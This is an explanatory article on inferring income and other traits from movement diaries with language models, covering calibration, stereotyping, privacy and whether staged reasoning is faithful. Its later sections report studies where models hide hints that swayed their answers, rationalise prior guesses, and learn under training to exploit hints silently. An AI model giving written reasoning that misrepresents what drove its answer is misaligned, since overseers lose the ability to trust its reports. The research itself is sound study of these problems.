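| Score | People | Right answers if calibrated | Actual right answers |
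|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 3 | 4 |

Based on its confidence scores, the model should have got 46 answers right, but it got 29. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of people at each score. In this example, the error is (8 + 10 + 1) ÷ 100, or 0.19. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.

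To be useful, confidence scores have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, as well as calibrated. If a model gave all 100 people a confidence of 29% and 29 of its labels were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone decide which labels to check.

Xie and colleagues don't define the five confidence levels or report how often answers at each level were right, but overall accuracy allows a rough test. Mistral-7B got 29.3% of incomes right, so its average confidence should be about 29%. If the five levels stand for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, its average score should be close to 2. An average of 3 or more would mean that the model was overconfident by at least 20 percentage points. The researchers have the scores and the true incomes, so they could publish the accuracy at each level.

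*Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) includes a prompt for a second call that checks the finished JSON and rates each field separately, with five labels from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect". Another version has the model argue why a value might be wrong before it gives a score from 0 to 100. HiCoTraj uses a single score for the whole answer. The 2026 prompts are more carefully designed and probably better, but their scores need the same comparison with true labels.

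With labelled cases, a researcher can replace the model's confidence score with the accuracy measured at that score. If answers with a score of 5 were right half the time, a 5 means a 50% chance of being right. This takes more labels than one might expect. If 20 people have a score of 5 and the model is right about 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 72%.

### Why rare groups disappear

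When classes are uneven, even a model that reasons well can miss the rare ones. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have very high incomes and 150 have high incomes. Half of the first group and 30% of the second visit a golf club, and nobody else does. A visit is evidence of a very high income, but the visitors include 25 people with very high incomes and 45 with high incomes, so the most likely label for any visitor is "high". If the model has no other evidence and picks the most likely label, it will identify none of the 50 people with very high incomes.

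Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between HiCoTraj's accuracy and its F1 scores to less reliable predictions for minority classes, and they plan to try giving those classes more weight. HiCoTraj would then find more of the rare cases but also mislabel more of the common ones.

Calibrated probabilities avoid this problem when the aim is to count how many people are in each group. If the model gives each of the 70 visitors a 36% chance of having a very high income, the chances add up to about 25, the true number, whereas counting the visitors labeled as very high income gives zero.

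Rare cases can also be lost before the final stage. In Zabolotnii's clinical system, the summary of the Italian notes never mentioned a foreign body in the airways, so the form missed all 11 cases.

### Does the answer come from the data?

*Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model's existing assumptions about who lives where and how they spend their time match real movements. The study used phone location data from 2021 for 8,756 neighbourhoods in and around Atlanta, Los Angeles, Miami and San Francisco. A model received a neighbourhood's income, ethnic make-up, transport and other characteristics, and classified its residents' movements as low, medium or high on each of eight measures, such as distance travelled.

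The best language model for each measure and city averaged 43.5% accuracy, compared with 58.0% for models trained on local data and 33.3% for random guessing. The language models therefore had some useful knowledge, but little of it was specific. Their accuracy was close to random guessing for the variety of routes that people take.

They also had Gemma-3-27B, the best of the language models overall, label each characteristic as raising or lowering each measure. They compared these labels with the directions in the real data for 28 combinations of seven measures and four cities. Gemma gave nine of the ten characteristics the same direction in almost all combinations.

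| Share of residents who are | Direction in the real data | Direction according to Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | Down in 27 of 28 | Up in 25, unclear in 3 |
| Hispanic or Latino | Down in 25 of 28 | Up in 21, down in 1, unclear in 6 |

For both groups in the table, the direction Gemma gave was usually the opposite of the real one. Gemma never linked the share of Black residents to more movement, unlike the other two ethnic shares. It linked that share to less movement in 25 combinations, and its direction was unclear in three.

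Gemma's directions came from a separate prompt that asked it to classify every neighbourhood characteristic as helping or restricting movement, so they may not reflect what determined its predictions.

HiCoTraj does the reverse, inferring a person's income from their movements, but it relies on the same kind of association. Gemma linked higher incomes to more movement in all 25 cases where it gave a clear direction. A model that makes this association might assign a higher income bracket to anyone who travels far, including a cleaner with a long commute.

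A researcher can test how much a label depends on the diary without knowing anyone's true income:

- Remove the diary and ask for a label anyway. The result is the model's default answer.
- Replace the place names with neutral ones, such as "Shop A". If few labels change, the names mattered little.
- Swap one detail that shouldn't matter, such as changing St. Brendan's Church to a mosque. If the bracket moves, the model is using religion as evidence of income.

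Some labels change between runs even when the prompt stays the same, so the researcher should first repeat the unchanged prompt. If 12% of labels differ between identical runs and 14% differ after the names are removed, the names had almost no effect. Even when removing a detail does change a label, this shows only that the model used the detail, possibly badly.

With true labels, the researcher can also calculate what the model would score if its labels went to random people. Suppose 40 people in 100 have middle incomes, 30 low and 30 high, and the model writes "middle" 70 times, "low" 20 times and "high" 10 times. Shuffled labels would be right for 0.7 × 40 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 37 people on average. If the model got 41 right, reading the diaries added only four. Cohen's kappa puts this on a scale where 0 means no better than shuffling and 1 means perfect:

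> kappa = (accuracy − shuffled accuracy) ÷ (1 − shuffled accuracy)

Kappa here is 0.04 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.06. Yu and Luo report a kappa of 0.49 for age with LLaVA and the staged prompt, so the photographs clearly mattered there. Xie and colleagues don't report kappa.

### Privacy and stereotyping

Labeling a person's income or age can harm them even when the label is right, because it reveals something they may not have chosen to share. About seven in ten of HiCoTraj's income labels are wrong, and a wrong label can lead a company or agency to treat someone according to an income or age that isn't theirs.

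Zero-shot prompts also make this kind of inference easier to attempt, because it now takes only a movement record and a prompt rather than a model trained on labelled data from thousands of people. Xie and colleagues describe uses in public health, urban planning and personalised transport. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded their work, which suggests that interest in the method extends beyond those uses.

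The diary itself is sensitive. The invented schoolworker's week includes a clinic and a church, and a real diary would include a home. Sending it to a commercial model gives this information to another company. Zabolotnii argues for running small models on local machines when patient data can't go to an outside service, and both of HiCoTraj's models are small enough to run that way.

Abrar and colleagues used data from people who had opted in to sharing their location, kept only neighbourhoods with at least 20 devices, and predicted averages instead of individual values. A study that needs only the income mix of a district could do the same without labelling individuals.

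Stereotypes can enter at any stage that interprets the data. In one of Yu and Luo's examples, the staged prompt led the model to label a baby boy as female, possibly because of a bunny-style outfit. Their prompt also had the model guess a name from a face and then treat that name as evidence of ethnicity, so the model relied partly on evidence it had made up. In a movement diary, the name of a church, restaurant or district could also lead the model to a stereotyped inference.

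Overall accuracy can hide such errors. A researcher with true labels should check whether the model places some groups too low more often than others, for example by comparing errors between neighbourhoods. Xie and colleagues do not report errors by group.

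## Do the written stages show how the answer was reached?

The written stages only partly show how the answer was reached. A reader can follow them and check most of the extracted facts, but models often reach answers in ways that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. Xie and colleagues don't report any test of whether HiCoTraj's stages determine its labels.

A "transparent" explanation can be one that is easy to follow, one that a reader can check against the data, or one that is faithful, meaning it reflects what determined the answer. If a model labeled the invented schoolworker's income "middle" only because of the word "Elementary", an explanation that cited the ordinary supermarket in line 2 of the diary would be easy to follow and consistent with the data, but unfaithful.

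Xie and colleagues write that limiting the extraction stage to description ensures "faithful generation". They mean that the output stays true to the data, which is different from faithfulness as defined here.

### Are separate steps easier to follow?

In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) had 20 employees of a large software company do a writing task twice with the same language model, Google's LaMDA. Each person used a single text box once and a chain of steps whose outputs they could edit once. Some made English–French flashcards for a trip to Paris, and others turned blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review. In the feedback chain, one step listed the speaker's problems, another suggested fixes and a third wrote the review.

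People rated the chain significantly higher for transparency, with an average of 5.4 out of 7. They also felt more in control (6.2 against 4.5) and better able to think through the task (6.0 against 3.6). Two judges who didn't know which version produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time.

The steps also changed how people worked. They reran the model without changing anything 51% of the time with the text box and 36% of the time with the chain. With the chain, they more often fixed part of an output, for example by removing a topic unrelated to travel before the next step used it. But nine people found the chain more complex, and four had trouble seeing how an edit would affect the final result.

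The transparency score measures how strongly people agreed that the system was transparent about how it reached its result. They had no way to check this, so a clear but misleading account could have scored just as well. The chain's last step worked from the lists people had edited, so their changes could directly affect the result. A staged prompt in a single call doesn't guarantee that the result comes from the written stages, because the model can still use the diary directly.

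### What can a reader check?

| Stage | What code or a reader can check | What they can't check this way |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Times, places and counts match the diary, and no visit is missing | Whether the later stages used the list |
| Analysis | Each pattern cites real facts, and any counts are right | Judgements such as "shops cheaply" |
| Inference | The cited evidence appears in the earlier stages, and the label is an allowed one | Whether the label is true, without labelled cases |

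Checking citations alone can miss unsupported claims. If the analysis stage states that the schoolworker "often eats out" and cites line 8, code will confirm that line 8 records a restaurant visit, but a reader who looks at the whole week will see that it was the only one.

Checks like these matter most when nobody knows the right answer. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made a general argument for them in a 2022 essay for Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. They contrast supervising outcomes, which means optimising a whole system for its final results, with supervising the process, which means breaking a task into steps people understand and judging each step directly. Their example is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

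Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that process supervision makes AI useful for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where results arrive too late to learn from. The same argument applies to income inference, since researchers rarely know people's true incomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a system trained on a measure of success will eventually find ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

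They concede that optimising the whole system can almost always improve any one measure, and that this approach became dominant in computer vision and language processing. One reader replied that developers would face strong pressure to optimise any real system this way, even if the steps then lost their separate meanings. The reader thought steps were more likely to survive because developers can easily reuse them in other systems.

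In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought applied the idea to reading scientific papers. They started with a simple breakdown of each task, compared the results with correct answers, found the step that had failed and improved it. On new test papers, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about language-processing research.

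These gains show that separate steps help developers locate errors. But the developers had the correct answers, so the results don't show that supervising steps works when outcomes are unknown. A researcher with 100 labelled diaries could work the same way, checking whether each wrong label came from a missed visit or a bad interpretation. This works only if the later stages depend on the earlier ones. If the model didn't use its list of visits to choose the label, correcting the list won't correct the label.

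### Testing whether the reasoning matters

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they change its written reasoning or the question and see whether the answer changes. In the main tests, they shorten the reasoning, insert an error into it, or plant a hint in the question. When they plant a hint, they also check whether the reasoning mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always "A". Such cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. They also found models justifying answers biased against certain demographic groups without mentioning the bias. This is a particular concern for HiCoTraj, because the name of a church or district could affect an income label while the written reasoning cites working hours.

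Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, shortened and altered a model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, at least, its answer depended on the written step.

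Across eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some sets than in others. On three sets of school-level science questions, shortening the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra problems it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning.

How much the answers depended on the written reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On logic questions from a civil service exam, the reasoning added only about one point of accuracy, but the answers depended on it more than in any other question set except algebra. HiCoTraj's stages could therefore reflect how it reaches its labels even if they don't make the labels more accurate.

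Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at difficulty. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. Asking for the answer in a new message would have let the model solve the question again from the start. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

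| Questions | Usual accuracy | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On the maths problems, the model usually reached the right answer without commenting on the inserted error. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error, and changing a number in a step of a hard arithmetic problem led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A model may get hard questions wrong on a second attempt anyway, but the wrong answers reused more of the inserted text than the right ones did, so the altered step probably caused many of them.

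HiCoTraj's income accuracy of 29.3% would put it at the hard end of this range, where errors in the written steps tend to carry through to the answer. The comparison is loose because income is hard to infer from a diary mostly for lack of information, while the reasoning questions contain everything needed to answer them.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested individual steps in 16 frontier models and classed the written steps of most of them as decorative. One exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, for which 74% to 88% of steps were necessary to reach the answer on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a set of medical questions, only 24% were. For two DeepSeek-R1 models, the share of necessary steps was 91% to 93% in mathematics but only 36% to 40% when they judged whether a text was positive or negative. Inferring income from a diary is closer to the medical and text tasks than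 to mathematics, so even a reasoning model's stages may be largely decorative there.

### What reasoning models leave out

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. They measured how often a model mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), which repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models.

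Young found that how often models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was a user's suggestion, models mentioned it 53.9% of the time.

These rates also depend on what each study counts as a mention. When Young scored the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Results from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a single percentage is weak evidence of how honest a model's reasoning is.

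In a keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in their thinking about 87.5% of the time, but in their final replies only 28.6% of the time. A reasoning model writes HiCoTraj's stages in its reply, after its thinking, so the stages could omit something that appeared in the thinking. A researcher who can see the thinking should therefore save it along with the stages.

Training for accuracy can make the omissions worse. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model learned arithmetic from problems with hints, 75% of which were correct, so it could score about 75% by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but rarely mentioned them. A model trained on income labels could likewise learn to rely on district names while its stages describe working hours.

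*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict because reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests replaces the reasoning with three dots in cases that the hint test marks as unfaithful. If the answer changes, the reasoning mattered even though it left out the hint. The criticism is fair because a hint can influence which steps a model writes, and those steps can then determine the answer. But a reader who wants to know whether a church affected an income label still needs the reasoning to mention the church.

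### Does splitting the question help?

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, ran the experiment most relevant to staged prompts. They compared three ways of having a model related to Claude 1.3 answer questions. One example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore did.

- **Chain of thought:** The model reasons freely in one call and then answers.
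- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** In one call, the model asks itself when each band formed, answers 1996 and 2004, and concludes "yes".
- **Factored decomposition:** The model writes the subquestions, then answers each in a separate call that contains neither the original question nor anything else the user wrote. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

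They tested 300 questions from each of four sets and measured faithfulness by inserting errors into the reasoning and by having the user suggest a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted error | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

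Splitting the question into subquestions within one call tripled the share of answers that changed after an inserted error. It also made the model more likely to accept the user's wrong suggestion, which never appeared in the written reasoning. Using separate calls greatly reduced this influence, because the calls that answered the subquestions didn't include the suggestion, but accuracy fell by about four points. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, and the separate call couldn't answer it.

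A different bias had little effect on any method. When the right answer to every solved example was "A", accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and 2.8 points with decomposition in one call. It rose by 2.1 points with factored decomposition, which the researchers attribute to noise. The advantage of separate calls therefore depends on the kind of bias in the prompt.

Running HiCoTraj's stages in a single call would most closely resemble decomposition in one call. An extraction call that leaves out the income question would resemble one of the separate calls. But HiCoTraj's stages are fixed, while the subquestions in decomposition depend on the question. The decomposition results also come from one old model, and the newer studies described here don't repeat the three-way comparison, so the effect could be larger or smaller on current models.

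Isolating the calls makes the steps matter more, but it also gives the later calls less information. Re-grounding the strict pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested, so that later calls could read the original problem, restored much of the lost accuracy. Many of the additional correct answers must therefore have depended on reading the problem itself. In a re-grounded staged prompt, the model can likewise take its label straight from the diary, whatever the earlier stages contain. A researcher may have to choose between the more accurate arrangement and the one whose stages better explain the label.

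### Reasoning that supports a guess

A model may also be more likely to give one answer before it writes anything, and then write reasoning to support that answer. Psychologists call this confirmation bias in people. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for it in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B, which Xie and colleagues also used.

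They estimated a model's initial belief from the probability it gave each answer when it didn't reason in writing. To measure how strong the belief was, they used entropy, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided):

> entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over the answers) ÷ log *n*

Here *p* is the probability of an answer and *n* is the number of answers. With three income brackets, for example, a model that gives them probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 0.58, while one that gives them 40%, 30% and 30% has an entropy of 0.99.

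On everyday reasoning questions, when the model favoured an answer more strongly at the start, its written reasoning tended to be shorter, to explain that answer, and to give fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to end in that answer. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, written reasoning seldom corrected it. These are correlations, and easy questions could produce some of the same pattern, because a model has less to write about them.

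The same study offers modest support for an extraction stage. On one set of questions, Wan and colleagues tested the models with and without the facts needed to answer. Written reasoning improved Mistral-7B's accuracy by 3.5 points without the facts and by 7.4 points with them. The gain also grew for Llama 3 8B, from 2.6 to 5.7 points, but shrank slightly for the third model. However, the researchers supplied correct facts, which a model would have to find itself in an extraction stage.

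In the diary example, the model could form a belief about people who work at schools as soon as it reads "Elementary". Having the model list other possible labels and the evidence against each one, as in the skeleton prompt, targets the one-sidedness that Wan and colleagues observed. This may not be enough, since the model can write weak alternatives to a label it already favours. Their measure can also be used to check the stages' effect. If forced answers match the staged labels on nearly every diary, the stages rarely change the model's first guess.

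### Editing a stage

Removing a stage from HiCoTraj barely changed its accuracy, but this is weak evidence about faithfulness. The remaining stages may make up for the missing one, and two versions with the same accuracy can label many people differently. Changing a stage's content instead of removing it avoids the first problem.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) changed intermediate steps on tasks where a fixed rule turns the step into the answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking checklist items as true or false, and the grade is the total points of the true items. If the model marks three items true, worth 2, 3 and 5 points, the grade is 10. If a researcher then changes the 5-point item to false and asks for the grade again, the model should answer 5.

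They tested 12 models on four tasks. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, the other model that Xie and colleagues used, with its thinking mode off. The last column, calculated here from the other two, is the share of initially consistent answers that stayed consistent after the edit.

| Task | Answer matched the model's own intermediate step | Answer matched before and after the edit | Share that followed the edit |
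|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 52% | 83% |
| Checking claims | 72% | 31% | 43% |
| Checking statements against a table | 28% | 19% | 68% |
| Predicting a program's output | 55% | 30% | 55% |

Across all 12 models, the average gap between the first two columns was 18 to 24 points on three tasks and about 7 points on the table task. The models ignored edits most often when they could answer without the intermediate step. On the programming task, the largest model (235 billion parameters) matched its own trace of the program 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time, probably because it could work out the answer from the program itself.

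Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that fixed one. An analyst who corrects a mistake in HiCoTraj's list of visits therefore can't assume that the income label will reflect the correction.

Stronger instructions helped inconsistently. Telling Qwen3-8B to treat the intermediate step as the ultimate truth raised its consistency score from 52% to 63% on chemistry grading, but lowered it from 31% to 21% on claims. Having the model pass the step to a program that calculated the answer worked much better, reducing the gap to less than 3 points in most cases. Much of the original gap may therefore come from difficulty with the calculation rather than from ignoring the step.

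A developer could do the same with HiCoTraj by having code turn the five indicator scores into an income bracket, which would guarantee that the label depends on the scores. But the model could still choose scores to fit a bracket it had already inferred, and the rule for combining the scores would need testing on labelled cases.

No fixed rule connects a person's visits to their income, so an edited diary has no single correct label. A researcher can still test whether the facts that a model cites as evidence matter more than the facts it leaves out:

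1. Run the staged prompt and save the extracted list, the label and the cited evidence.
2. Run the later stages again on the same list to see how many labels change by chance.
3. Change one fact that the model cited, such as replacing the discount supermarket with an expensive one, and run the later stages again.
4. Start again from the original list, make a similar change to a fact that the model didn't cite, and run the later stages again.

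Suppose that, in 500 diaries, 6% of labels change between identical runs, 9% change after an edit to an uncited fact, and 32% change after an edit to a cited one. Then the cited evidence clearly affects the labels. If instead only 10% change after an edit to a cited fact, the evidence field explains very little about the labels.

Running steps 2 to 4 both with and without the diary in the later calls would show how much the model relies on the list when it has another source. When the diary is included, the model behaves well if it keeps its label because it has noticed the contradiction and writes this down. If it keeps the label but cites the expensive supermarket as evidence of a modest income, its explanation played no part in its choice.
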